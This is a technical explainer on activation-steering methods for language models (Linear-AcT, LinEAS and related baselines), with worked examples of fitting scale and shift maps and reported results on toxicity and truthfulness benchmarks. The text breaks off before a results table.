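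This rule makes the map discontinuous at the ends of the range. In the example the range is 0 to 2, so the map sends 2 to 5 but leaves 2.1 unchanged. If a new sentence comes from the same distribution as the n source sentences, its average falls outside their range with probability 2/(n + 1), or about 6% for 32 sentences.

The researchers tested the rule on Gemma2-2B by varying the range from the middle fifth of the source values to the full observed range, and then removing the limit. For Linear-AcT, the full observed range gave the lowest toxicity among the settings that raised perplexity by less than 1. Perplexity rose more without a limit.

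### Strength, and folding the map into the weights

At strength λ, an exact map moves each value a fraction λ of the way to its partner in the target list, which multiplies the squared distance by (1 − λ)². In the example, λ = 0.5 turns 0, 1 and 2 into 0.5, 2 and 3.5, and the squared distance drops from 4.67 to 1.17. At λ = 1 the two lists match, and a larger λ moves values past their partners.

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues present this bounded, interpretable strength as an advantage over ActAdd, CAA and ITI, whose multipliers have no natural maximum. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because λ = 1 is just as interpretable for any mean-difference vector, where it makes the two means equal.

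Once λ is fixed, a map that follows a linear layer can be folded into that layer's weights. The blend of old and new values, (1 − λ)a + λ(ωa + β), equals sa + λβ with s = 1 + λ(ω − 1). If the layer computes Wx + d, multiplying each row of W by its own s and replacing d with s ⊙ d + λβ makes the layer produce the steered activation directly. The folded model needs no additional memory or computation. Keeping λ adjustable requires leaving the map separate, which adds one multiplication and one addition per coordinate, very little compared with the model's matrix products.

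A map can be folded exactly into a linear layer only if it is affine everywhere. The default setting for toxicity uses a map that switches off outside the observed range, so that map cannot be folded exactly. It needs a check at run time and two more stored numbers per coordinate, which brings the total storage for all 52 normalisation points of Gemma2-2B to just under two megabytes.

### Earlier methods in the same notation

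Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues argue that most earlier steering methods are special cases of one formula, ωa + β. Their comparison includes two methods that intervene on selected neurons. Det-zero (2022) sets the activation of a neuron that detects the concept to a constant. AurA (2024) shrinks a neuron's activation in proportion to how well the neuron separates toxic from non-toxic text.

| Method | Scale ω | Shift β | How it summarises a text's tokens |
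|---|---|---|---|
| Det-zero | 0 | Target mean | Maximum |
| AurA | 1 minus a separation score | 0 | Maximum |
| ActAdd | 1 | Difference for one pair of prompts | Last token |
| CAA | 1 | Difference of means | Last token |
| ITI, mean version | 1 | Difference of means | Last token |
| ITI, probe version | 1 | Direction from a classifier | Last token |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | Difference of means | Average |
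| Linear-AcT | Fitted | Fitted | Average |

The methods share a form but have different fitting rules, and only Linear-AcT derives both the scale and the shift from one criterion. The comparison simplifies some of the methods. ActAdd, as Turner and colleagues described it, has a separate vector for each token position, so a single shift does not capture it. The comparison omits MiMiC, which would not fit because its matrix mixes coordinates.

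### Fitting the layers in order

Linear-AcT uses sequential fitting, which works as follows:

1. Run the source and target texts up to the first insertion point, average over tokens, and fit a scale and a shift for each coordinate.
2. Switch this first map on and run the texts on to the second insertion point.
3. Fit the second map to the activations found there, switch it on as well, and continue in the same way to the last insertion point.

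Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues estimate that fitting the maps in sequence doubles the compute needed to collect activations, compared with fitting them independently. Sorting the values takes less compute than running the model. Each later map is fitted with the earlier ones applied at full strength, so strictly speaking, the later maps match the activations they receive only at λ = 1.

The procedure leaves open whether the target texts should also pass through the maps. In the formula that the paper prints, they do. If C₁ and D₁ are the source and target activations at the first insertion point, then

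C₂ = f₂(T₁(C₁)) and D₂ = f₂(T₁(D₁))

The consequences are easiest to see if f₂ passes its input on unchanged. In the example, T₁ turns the source values into 1, 3 and 5, which match the target. But it also turns the target values 1, 3 and 5 into 3, 7 and 11. This creates a new gap between source and target, so the second fit gives 2a + 1 again. The second map then moves the source values to 3, 7 and 11, far beyond the original target. If the target texts had gone through the unmodified model, the second map would have left the source values unchanged.

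The size of this effect is unknown, because a real f₂ does much more than pass values on and the paper compares sequential fitting only with independent fitting. In LinEAS, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues run the target texts through the unmodified model.

An appendix of the AcT paper makes the comparison with independent fitting, using the same toxicity test as the main experiments. Each percentage is the share of completions that the classifier flagged as toxic.

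| Model and position | Map | Toxic, independent | Toxic, sequential | Perplexity, independent | Perplexity, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, attention output | Mean-AcT | 1.12% | 1.06% | 13.90 | 14.08 |
| Gemma2-2B, attention output | Linear-AcT | 0.97% | 0.90% | 14.04 | 14.21 |
| Gemma2-2B, normalisation | Mean-AcT | 0.62% | 0.54% | 14.11 | 14.21 |
| Gemma2-2B, normalisation | Linear-AcT | 0.65% | 0.56% | 14.54 | 14.79 |
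| Llama3-8B, attention output | Mean-AcT | 1.40% | 1.38% | 9.35 | 9.56 |
| Llama3-8B, attention output | Linear-AcT | 1.38% | 1.35% | 9.38 | 9.56 |

Sequential fitting gave lower toxicity in all six rows, and Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues conclude that it works better. But the largest difference is 0.09 percentage points, less than one completion in a thousand, and most standard deviations between runs are several times larger. Perplexity was also higher in every row, so the sequential maps may simply have steered a little more strongly. On this evidence, correcting each map for the ones before it reduces toxicity very little further. The dependence between layers may matter less than expected, or fitting in order may correct only part of it.

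### Toxicity

In the main toxicity experiment, Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B each completed 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts five times. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues tried several insertion points and strengths for each method and reported the lowest toxicity among the settings that raised perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by less than 1.

| Method | Gemma2-2B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU | Llama3-8B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU |
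|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| ActAdd | 3.96% | 14.69 | 53.0% | 5.57% | 9.71 | 65.5% |
| AurA | 2.12% | 14.18 | 53.0% | 1.90% | 9.52 | 65.5% |
| ITI, probe version | 0.74% | 14.90 | 52.6% | 1.60% | 9.48 | 64.7% |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6% | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3% | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

Linear-AcT cut toxic completions by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma2-2B and 4.3 on Llama3-8B, with modest losses elsewhere. Mean-AcT did the same without a scale, and it raised perplexity less on Gemma2-2B, by 0.23 instead of 0.81. Only about five completions in a thousand were still toxic, so neither method could do much better than the other. When another language model judged the completions, the toxicity scores were also nearly equal on Gemma2-2B (4.10% for Mean-AcT and 4.14% for Linear-AcT), but Mean-AcT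 did better on Llama3-8B (5.60% against 6.68%).

Linear-AcT's lead over ITI is also modest, and the comparison uses ITI with probe directions, which Li and colleagues had found weaker than ITI with mean differences. But ITI was much more sensitive to its settings. Its best strength was 8 on Gemma2-2B and 3 on Llama3-8B. When the researchers moved ITI from the attention output of Gemma2-2B to the MLP, toxicity rose from 0.74% to 4.50%, which is worse than with no steering. With Linear-AcT, toxicity stayed between 0.56% and 1.30% at all three positions in that model, always with λ = 1.

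Linear-AcT was less dependable in the MLP of Llama3-8B, where the researchers had to lower λ to 0.8 to stay within the perplexity limit. Toxicity was still 2.23%, and MMLU dropped by 3.4 points.

Adding the scale did give a better result on one measure, Self-BLEU, which rises as a model's completions become more alike. Gemma2-2B scored 0.130 without steering, 0.134 with Linear-AcT, 0.140 with Mean-AcT and 0.144 with ITI. The standard deviations were 0.002 or 0.003, so the difference between the two AcT versions is small but probably real. A mean shift cannot change how much the activation values vary, which may be why the fitted scale preserved slightly more of the completions' original variety.

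### Inducing concepts and truthful answers

The scale made a clearer difference when the goal was to add a concept. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues chose seven concepts, among them football, cloud and church. For each one, the target set was 700 sentences containing the concept, and the source set was 700 sentences about other things. They generated 500 texts with Gemma2-2B at each of several steering strengths and used Llama3-8B-instruct to judge whether the concept was present.

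With Linear-AcT, the concept appeared most often near λ = 1, in a median of 87% of texts, and higher strengths reduced both its presence and the quality of the text. Mean-AcT peaked at about λ = 2.5. ITI reached a similar result to Linear-AcT, but at a strength of about 5. So the scale mainly moved the best strength to where the theory predicts it, rather than making a stronger effect possible. This removes the need to search for the best strength. The scale had no such advantage in the toxicity results, where Mean-AcT also did best at λ = 1.

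The published samples show that the effect is gradual. Without steering, a text that opens with "Once upon a time" continues with an old man who gathers mushrooms in the forest. At λ = 0.5 with the football map, it becomes a story about a woman who plays soccer with her friends on Saturdays. At λ = 1, the model drops the story and writes about the history of football in England. The samples for flower and cloud also turn from a fairy tale into something like an encyclopedia entry, so the full map changed the style as well as the topic.

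To measure truthfulness, the researchers counted how often the model gave the true answer the highest probability on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA. They adjusted the strength of ITI and ActAdd so that neither method lost more on MMLU than AcT did, to within 0.1 points.

| Method | Gemma2-2B: correct | MMLU | Llama3-8B: correct | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 53.1% | 25.5% | 65.4% |
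| ActAdd | 23.0% | 52.8% | 26.2% | 65.4% |
| ITI, probe version | 24.5% | 51.4% | 30.1% | 64.7% |
| Mean-AcT | 25.1% | 51.8% | 32.9% | 64.8% |
| Linear-AcT | 26.0% | 51.5% | 33.2% | 64.8% |

Most of the gain again comes from the shift. The scale adds 0.9 points on Gemma2-2B, about three standard deviations, and 0.3 points on Llama3-8B, which is within the noise. Apple's web summary of the work by Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues reports increases of "4.9x and 7.5x", but its table shows gains of about 5 and 8 percentage points, or factors of 1.2 and 1.3.

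These scores also depend on steering all the normalisation layers. At the attention output of Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT reached only 21.7% and ITI 23.2%, and ITI also scored higher at the MLP. In the MLP of Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT scored 26.4% and lowered MMLU to 61.0%, while ITI scored 30.1% with almost no loss in MMLU. Linear-AcT was robust to the steering position on toxicity in Gemma2-2B, but not on this task.

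### Correlations and the choice of axes

Separate positive scales and shifts cannot change the correlations between coordinates, so the steered toxic activations keep the correlations of toxic text even if Linear-AcT matches every coordinate perfectly. Later work still treats coordinates separately for practical reasons. *TraceRouter++* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a joint transport map for all selected coordinates as the ideal, then solves for one coordinate at a time by assuming that the coordinates are conditionally independent.

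Because Linear-AcT treats each coordinate separately, its result also depends on the choice of axes. In the earlier example of two coordinates whose correlation is 0 in the source and 0.6 in the target, Linear-AcT leaves the activations unchanged. But if the same activations are measured along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), the target coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.6 and 0.4. With Gaussian activations and ample data, Linear-AcT then finds scales of 1.265 and 0.632 and reproduces the target exactly, as MiMiC does. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that Linear-AcT can rescale but not rotate, and trains a full affine map, Wz + b, as a comparison.

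Whether the model's own axes are a good choice depends on the insertion point. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so each coordinate has a distinct role. The residual stream of Llama3-8B, however, can be rotated without changing the probability the model gives any text, as long as all the matrices that read from the stream or write to it are adjusted accordingly. This works because the normalisation layers divide a vector by its overall size, which a rotation does not change, and their coordinate-wise factors can be moved into the next matrix. A mean shift or MiMiC map computed on the rotated model has the same effect as one computed on the original, but Linear-AcT generally finds different scales and steers the two models differently. The distributional loss of LinEAS also depends on the axes, because it adds up 1D distances along the model's own coordinates.

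### Maps from averages, applied to single tokens

Linear-AcT fits its scale by comparing the spreads of sentence averages, but applies it to single tokens, which vary much more. Suppose that, at one coordinate, tokens are independent and have the same roughly Gaussian distribution in both sets, with variance 1. Suppose also that toxic sentences have 10 tokens and non-toxic ones have 40. The sentence averages then have standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.16. With enough data, Linear-AcT correctly leaves the mean unchanged, but it fits a scale of about 0.5. This halves every token's distance from the mean, even though tokens in the two sets have the same spread. Tokens in real sentences are not independent, which weakens the effect, but a difference in length between the two sets can still distort the scale.

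The observed range has the same problem. In this example, the averages of 32 toxic sentences typically lie within about 0.65 of the mean. About half of all single tokens fall outside that interval, so the map leaves them unchanged even at λ = 1. With 500 sentences, about a third of tokens still fall outside the range. Limiting the map to the observed range may therefore protect perplexity partly by leaving many tokens unsteered.

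Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues also tried fitting the map on only the last token of each sentence. On Gemma2-2B, this lowered toxicity to 0.47%, compared with 0.70% when they averaged over tokens. But it also lowered the MMLU score from 53.1% to 48.5%, compared with 51.9% for averaging. Taking the maximum or minimum over tokens gave higher toxicity and lower MMLU scores than averaging. Of the four methods, averaging was the best compromise between toxicity and MMLU, even though the map is not applied to averages.

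In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) object to the averages for another reason. They argue that averaging over a set of examples mixes in unrelated concepts and noise, and lets a few tokens dominate. They therefore give more weight to the target sentences that best express the concept, which they find with influence functions. These functions estimate how a model's outputs would change if a given sentence counted for more in its training. The weights differ from layer to layer. Sorting still solves the matching problem, but a heavily weighted target sentence takes up a larger share of the ranking and so receives several source values. Dixon and colleagues report better steering than existing transport methods on toxicity, concept induction and truthfulness, with little loss of model quality. However, their weights apply to whole sentences, and each sentence still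 enters the fit as an average over its tokens.

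## LinEAS: how the maps of all layers are trained together

Like Linear-AcT, LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering) uses coordinate-wise maps and compares sorted source and target values. It fits the maps of all layers together by gradient descent, whereas Linear-AcT fits them one layer at a time with a closed formula.

The abstract of *LinEAS* (2025), the conference version of the paper, calls layer-by-layer methods "inherently crude" because each map is tuned to one layer without accounting for its effect on later layers. In the preprint, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues add that fitting the layers in order only partly fixes this, and they attribute poor results on new inputs to the remaining problem. Their explanation relies partly on the claim that joint training can match the target activations more closely on the training texts, which a short argument proves. It also relies on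 a closer match leading to better text on new prompts, which only experiments can settle.

### The training procedure

Training works as follows:

1. Run the target texts once through the unmodified model. At every insertion point, average each text's activations over its tokens and store the result.
2. Run the source texts through the model with all the maps switched on, and average the output of each map over tokens.
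3. At every coordinate of every layer, sort the source values and the target values across texts, and compute the average squared gap between values of the same rank.
4. Add up these distances over all coordinates and all layers.
5. Compute how the total would change with each scale and shift, move all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it, and return to step 2.

Let uᵢ be the i-th smallest source value at coordinate j of layer ℓ, after the map, and let vᵢ be the i-th smallest target value there. With n texts on each side, the loss is

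loss = Σ over ℓ, Σ over j, (1/n) Σ over i, (uᵢ − vᵢ)²

An implementation has to sort each coordinate's values across texts, because the distance defined in the preprint compares one coordinate across texts. The preprint instead describes the sort as running "along the feature axis", which would order the coordinates of a single text.

The target texts never pass through the maps, so the target values stay the same throughout training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 28 layers of 1,536 coordinates each, 32 target texts give about 1.4 million stored numbers. Fixed targets avoid the problem with the formula printed for Linear-AcT, where each map also moves the target that the next map has to reach. But because the target texts don't pass through the maps, the loss doesn't limit what the maps do to non-toxic text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which reuses this loss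 for maps that depend on the input, adds a penalty for changing activations that should stay as they are.

As Dixon and colleagues note, LinEAS averages over tokens just as Linear-AcT does. During training, however, later layers process the individual tokens that each map produces. If a map squeezes the activations of individual tokens too close together but leaves the averages at its own layer in the right place, the averages at later layers may shift, which raises the loss. Joint training can then adjust the earlier map. Linear-AcT's formula for one layer does not take these later effects into account.

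### What the loss measures

Every term in the loss compares activations rather than output text. The calculation leaves out the last part of the network, which turns the final edited activations into scores for the next token. The model processes the given texts during training but generates none. A low loss therefore means only that toxic comments produce roughly the same activations as non-toxic comments, coordinate by coordinate.

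The sum over layers is also unweighted, so layers with large activations can dominate the training. Because the gaps are squared, a layer whose activations are ten times as large as another's contributes a hundred times as much for the same relative mismatch. Each map affects the terms of its own layer and all later layers, so earlier maps influence more of the sum.

Maiorca, one of the LinEAS authors, explains in the doctoral thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) that the loss compares coordinates one at a time because a few dozen texts are too few to reliably compare full multivariate distributions over thousands of coordinates. Maiorca also reports that summing 1D distances gave better steering in practice than Sinkhorn divergences, a smoothed form of optimal transport that compares whole vectors.

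Summing the losses of several layers can detect some of the differences that a single layer's loss misses. In the earlier example, sources at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and targets at (0, 1) and (1, 0) had a loss of zero. If the next layer multiplies the two coordinates, the sources become 0 and 1, the targets both become 0, and the average squared gap is 0.5. The multiplication turns the difference in correlation into a difference in the values of one coordinate, which the loss can measure.

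### One gradient step

The earlier example with source values 0, 1 and 2 and target values 1, 3 and 5 shows how an update works at a single coordinate. Suppose training starts with no steering, so the scale ω is 1 and the shift b is 0. The gaps between mapped source values and their targets are −1, −2 and −3. For n values, the derivatives of the average squared gap are

derivative for b = (2/n) Σ gap

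derivative for ω = (2/n) Σ gap × source value

which gives −4 for b and −5.33 for ω. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update subtracts a tenth of each, so b becomes 0.4 and ω becomes 1.53. The squared distance falls from 4.67 to 1.28 in this one step. With only one layer, repeating the step leads to the map 2a + 1, the same answer that Linear-AcT's formula gives directly.

Sorting does not complicate the derivative, because a tiny change in the values almost never changes their order. Training can treat the current pairs as fixed when computing the derivative, then sort the values again at the next step.

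When several layers have maps, each map also affects the distances at later layers. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, accounts for these effects by applying the chain rule backwards from the last layer to the first. The derivative for an early shift is the sum of its effects on the distances at its own layer and every later layer. The gradients pass through the frozen parts of the model, but the update changes only the scales and shifts. This takes more computation than a closed-form solution, so fitting takes minutes instead of seconds.

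In the toxicity experiments, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues trained the maps for 1,000 steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and declined along a cosine curve. In the code they released with *LinEAS*, the example for Qwen2.5-1.5B uses the same settings, with plain gradient descent and maps on the normalisation layer after attention. Each step used all 32 sentences on each side, so the model processed the same 32 toxic sentences 1,000 times.

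### Why the batch size matters

With larger datasets, each step uses only a random batch of texts, and the batch size affects the result. The instructions with the code recommend at least four texts per batch. To see why small batches are a problem, suppose the source and target values at some coordinate have the same distribution, so that the right scale is 1. If each batch has one source text and one target text, there is nothing to sort, and the pairs are random. The straight line that best predicts one random number from an unrelated one is flat. So if we consider only this layer, training would lower the scale to 0 and give every text the same value.

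Larger batches reduce the problem, because sorting then pairs low values with low and high with high. For Gaussian values, the scale that minimises the average loss over many random batches is about 0.57 with four texts per batch and 0.92 with 32. The main toxicity experiment avoids this bias, since every batch contains all the data. In a larger experiment, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues drew batches of 32 from 1,024 sentences, and at that batch size the bias should be fairly small. For image generation, they used batches of only four.

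### Three ways to fit two shifts

A small example shows where joint training gains its advantage. The activations have one coordinate, and maps are inserted at two layers. Each map can only add a constant, b₁ at the first layer and b₂ at the second. The first map receives the model's input unchanged, and the model squares that map's output before passing it to the second. The source values are −1 and 1, and the target values are 0 and 4. Without the maps, both source values become 1 at the second layer, and the target values become 0 and 16.

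Without steering, the loss at the first layer is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5. At the second layer it is (1² + 15²)/2 = 113, so the total is 118.

Independent fitting matches the averages at each layer of the unmodified model. At the first layer, the source average is 0 and the target average is 2, so b₁ = 2. At the second, the averages are 1 and 8, so b₂ = 7. But after the first map is applied, the sources enter the second stretch as 1 and 3, and their squares are 1 and 9. The second map adds 7, which gives 8 and 16, while the targets are 0 and 16. The loss is 1 at the first layer and 64/2 = 32 at the second, for a total of 33.

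Sequential fitting also starts with b₁ = 2. It then computes the second shift from the values that actually reach it, 1 and 9. Their average is 5, so b₂ = 3, and the sources end up at 4 and 12. Both are 4 away from their targets, so the second layer's loss is 16 and the total loss is 17.

To find the joint solution, write both losses in terms of b₁ and b₂. The loss at the first layer is

((b₁ − 1)² + (b₁ − 3)²)/2 = (b₁ − 2)² + 1

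At the second layer, the sources become (b₁ − 1)² + b₂ and (b₁ + 1)² + b₂. Their average is b₁² + 1 + b₂, and the best b₂ makes this equal to the target average of 8, so b₂ = 7 − b₁². The two source values are then 4b₁ apart (for positive b₁), while the targets are 16 apart. Each source value misses its target by half the difference, 8 − 2b₁, so the total loss is

(b₁ − 2)² + 1 + (8 − 2b₁)²

Its derivative is 2(b₁ − 2) − 4(8 − 2b₁) = 10b₁ − 36, which is zero at b₁ = 3.6. This gives b₂ = 7 − 12.96 = −5.96. The sources become 2.6 and 4.6 at the first layer, 6.76 and 21.16 after squaring, and 0.8 and 15.2 after adding b₂.

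| Fitting | b₁ | b₂ | Sources at layer 1 (targets 0, 4) | Sources at layer 2 (targets 0, 16) | Loss, layer 1 | Loss, layer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5 | 113 | 118 |
| Independent | 2 | 7 | 1, 3 | 8, 16 | 1 | 32 | 33 |
| Sequential | 2 | 3 | 1, 3 | 4, 12 | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Joint | 3.6 | −5.96 | 2.6, 4.6 | 0.8, 15.2 | 3.56 | 0.64 | 4.2 |

The joint solution matches worse at the first layer, where the loss rises from 1 to 3.56, but far better at the second, where it falls from 16 to 0.64. A constant added after the square moves both values by the same amount, so spreading them apart requires a larger shift before the square.

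In the sequential solution, b₁ = 2 minimizes the first layer's loss, so a small change in b₁ has no first-order effect on that loss. But the second layer's loss changes at a rate of −16 per unit of b₁, so a slightly larger b₁ would lower the total. Sequential fitting never computes this rate, because it fixes b₁ before it reaches the second layer.

### When joint training can lower the loss

Joint training searches over all combinations of maps, including those that sequential and independent fitting find. The lowest total loss over all combinations therefore cannot be higher than the total loss from either method, for any model and any number of layers.

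But gradient descent may not find the lowest total loss. The example has a second, much worse minimum at b₁ = −2.8 and b₂ = −0.84, with a loss of 29.8. There, squaring has reversed the order of the two source values, and any small change to b₁ or b₂ raises the loss. If training starts from no steering, both sources have the value 1 at the second layer, so the sort has to break a tie. Pairing the original −1 with the target 0 increases b₁, and small steps then lead to b₁ = 3.6. The opposite pairing decreases b₁ to −2.8, and the result is worse than the sequential one. Exact ties are rare in real activations, but a loss computed through a deep network can have many such local minima. Starting from the sequential solution and accepting only steps that lower the loss would guarantee a result at least as good.

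The gain from joint training also depends on how flexible the maps are. If the first map in the example could rescale as well as shift, the map 2a + 2 would take −1 and 1 exactly to 0 and 4. Squaring would then give 0 and 16, so the second layer would need no correction. Sequential fitting would reach a total loss of zero, leaving nothing for joint training to improve. Joint training can help only where an early layer leaves a mismatch that matters later. Coordinate-wise maps in a real model usually leave such a mismatch, because they cannot change correlations and a straight line rarely fits every coordinate exactly.

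The joint solution also depends on how the layers are weighted. In the example, the second layer's values are larger only because the model squares them. Dividing them by 4 would put the targets at 0 and 4 in both layers and multiply the second layer's loss by 1/16. The best b₁ would then be 2.4, much closer to the sequential value of 2. The compromise at b₁ = 3.6 therefore partly reflects the scale of the second layer's values. The LinEAS formula does not correct for differences in scale, and the layers with the largest activations may not matter most for toxicity.

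Jointly trained maps can also depend more on one another. At half strength, the shifts in the example become 1.8 and −2.98 for the joint solution and 1 and 1.5 for the sequential one. The joint solution then has the higher total loss, 65.8 compared with 58.3. Its first map overshoots and its second corrects for this, but because squaring is not linear, the correction no longer matches the overshoot when both are halved. Training minimises the loss only with every map at full strength.

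### The sparse group lasso

Joint training makes it possible to choose which activations to steer while fitting the maps. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues do this by adding a penalty from statistics, the sparse group lasso, to the loss. A scale of 1 and a shift of 0 leave a coordinate unchanged, so the penalty grows with the distance from these values:

penalty = γ₁ Σ over ℓ (‖ω − 1‖₁ + ‖b‖₁) + γ₂ Σ over ℓ √d (‖ω − 1‖₂ + ‖b‖₂)

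Here ω and b are the scales and shifts of layer ℓ, d is its number of coordinates, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the strength of the two parts. The first part uses the sum of the absolute values, ‖·‖₁, which tends to make individual entries exactly zero. The second uses the ordinary length of the whole vector, ‖·‖₂, which tends to make all the entries of a layer zero together. The factor √d adjusts for the size of the layer.

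Ordinary gradient steps rarely land on exactly zero. After each gradient step, the algorithm therefore shrinks the parameters in two steps, which it applies to ω − 1 and to b separately:

1. Soft-thresholding moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount τ₁. Entries smaller than τ₁ in absolute value become exactly zero.
2. Group shrinkage multiplies the whole vector by 1 − τ₂/length. If the length is less than τ₂, every entry becomes zero.

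Suppose a layer has the three shifts 0.5, −0.05 and 0.3, and both thresholds are 0.1. Soft-thresholding gives 0.4, 0 and 0.2. This vector has length 0.447, so group shrinkage multiplies it by 1 − 0.1/0.447 = 0.776. The result is 0.31, 0 and 0.16, so the second coordinate is no longer shifted. In another layer with shifts 0.12, −0.05 and 0.08, soft-thresholding leaves 0.02, 0 and 0. This vector's length, 0.02, is below the threshold, so group shrinkage sets all of the layer's shifts to zero. The layer is unsteered if every entry of ω − 1 also becomes zero.

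The two shrinkage steps, in this order, exactly minimise the sum of the two penalties and half the squared distance from the point that the gradient step reached. But for the whole procedure to minimise the printed loss, τ₁ should be the learning rate times γ₁, and τ₂ the learning rate times γ₂√d. As printed in the preprint, the algorithm uses γ₁ and γ₂ alone, so it shrinks the parameters by the same amount at every step while the declining learning rate makes the gradient steps smaller. The penalty therefore gains weight during training, and the same γ₁ can give different results with a different learning rate or number of steps.

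The penalty also shrinks the parameters that survive. A common remedy is refitting, which means training only the surviving parameters for some further steps without the penalty. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues tried this, saw no improvement and left it out. They also found that the entries of ω − 1 and b have similar sizes, so they used the same penalty strength for both.

A layer-by-layer method could include a similar penalty at each layer, but it could not trade off steering at one layer against steering at another. If two layers can each correct the same mismatch, independent fitting may steer at both, while joint training can reduce the penalty by steering at only one. The main toxicity comparison sets the penalty to zero, so it tests joint training without sparsity. In separate tests, the penalty reduced the share of activations being steered to about 1%, and toxicity stayed about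 the same.

### How many numbers the maps contain

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, one map per layer requires 28 × 1,536 × 2 = 86,016 parameters. The model has about 18,000 times as many weights. The corresponding counts for the four models in the toxicity experiments are as follows.

| Model | Maps | Coordinates per map | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 1,536 | 86,016 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3,584 | 200,704 |
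| Gemma2-2B | 52 | 2,304 | 239,616 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 30 | 4,096 | 245,760 |

LinEAS needs more parameters on Gemma2-2B than on the much larger Qwen2.5-7B because it puts maps at all 52 of Gemma2-2B's extra normalisation layers. At the same insertion points, Linear-AcT needs the same number of parameters, and a steering vector needs half as many. The versions of two other trained methods tested on Qwen2.5-1.5B had several times as many parameters as LinEAS. ReFT, which trains small edits to the residual stream, had about 390,000, and the fine-tuning baseline, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights, had about 540,000.

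LinEAS has the same number of parameters as Linear-AcT, so a better result at the same positions must come from the fitting. The original Linear-AcT experiments also limited the maps to the observed range when reducing toxicity, while the LinEAS formula applies the map to every value, so a comparison between the methods can involve more than joint versus sequential training.

### From the training loss to new prompts

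A lower loss on 32 toxic sentences does not guarantee a lower loss on other toxic sentences. The two-layer example shows how the advantage of joint training can reverse. If the shifts and targets stay the same but the source values change from −1 and 1 to 0 and 2, the sequential shifts move the sources to 2 and 4 at the first layer and 7 and 19 at the second, for a total loss of 31. The joint shifts move them to 3.6 and 5.6, then 7 and 25.4, for a total loss of 76.4. The larger first shift was right for the original values, but squaring magnifies the error when the inputs change.

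The joint maps can also produce values that the unmodified model never would. The second layer's output is a square, so it is never negative without steering. With the joint shifts, a new source value of −2 becomes (−2 + 3.6)² − 5.96 = −3.4, while the sequential shifts give 3. In a language model, the next layers would receive an input unlike anything in their training, and their response would be hard to predict.

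This example has only two source values and a very simple model, so it does not show that joint training generalises worse. With more varied data, the maps would have to work for many inputs at once, and a better fit to the training texts might well carry over to new ones. But joint training on 32 sentences adjusts tens of thousands of parameters to the particular activations those sentences produce in all the layers, including differences between the two sets that are unrelated to toxicity. More steps lower the training loss further, but Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues found that training for 10,000 steps on 32 sentences gradually damaged the model's general abilities, which they attribute to overfitting.

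## Joint against layer-by-layer training: the toxicity experiments

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues tested how well the jointly trained maps work on new prompts, using four open models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma2-2B, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). Each method learned from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic Jigsaw sentences. They then scored the steered models' completions of the RTP and TET prompts and averaged the results over four runs. A later version has some different scores and a different strong baseline, so the figures below are from the preprint unless otherwise noted.

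### The baselines and their settings

LinEAS ran for 1,000 steps without the sparsity penalty, with its maps on the normalisation layers. Linear-AcT used its default settings at full strength on the attention outputs. The probe version of ITI also acted on the attention outputs, at a strength of 0.5, the best value found in a short search. Judging by its parameter count, it shifted the whole attention output in every layer, not only the heads with the most accurate probes.

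CAA and ReFT (which learns small edits to activations by training on the model's output text) modified the residual stream, as in their original papers. Both are designed for paired examples, which the toxicity data lack.

The strongest baseline used reinforcement learning. Its reward came from the same RoBERTa classifier that scored the test, an advantage no ordinary user would have. It trained a LoRA adapter (small matrices added to the attention weights) with the standard algorithm proximal policy optimisation. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues tuned its settings for low toxicity at a perplexity close to LinEAS's.

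### Results with 32 sentences

The first table gives the percentage of toxic completions, with RTP before the slash and TET after it.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 / 23.09 | 4.00 / 13.39 | 4.30 / 18.62 | 3.92 / 25.16 |
| Prompting | 4.07 / 21.02 | 4.60 / 12.32 | 4.20 / 15.69 | 6.80 / 21.22 |
| CAA, all layers | 1.15 / 5.77 | 0.80 / 2.44 | 0.07 / 0.33 | 1.20 / 9.25 |
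| ReFT | 2.57 / 18.17 | 2.85 / 11.15 | 2.25 / 10.39 | 3.33 / 20.38 |
| ITI | 1.87 / 18.16 | 1.17 / 7.15 | 2.83 / 15.18 | 2.97 / 20.68 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.50 / 13.88 | 1.60 / 7.76 | 2.23 / 11.08 | 2.25 / 16.04 |
| LinEAS | 1.07 / 12.70 | 0.73 / 4.02 | 2.30 / 12.09 | 1.88 / 15.39 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.07 / 7.94 | 0.83 / 3.47 | 1.97 / 5.07 | 1.30 / 6.59 |

The second gives utility for the same runs, with perplexity before the slash and the MMLU score in percent after it.

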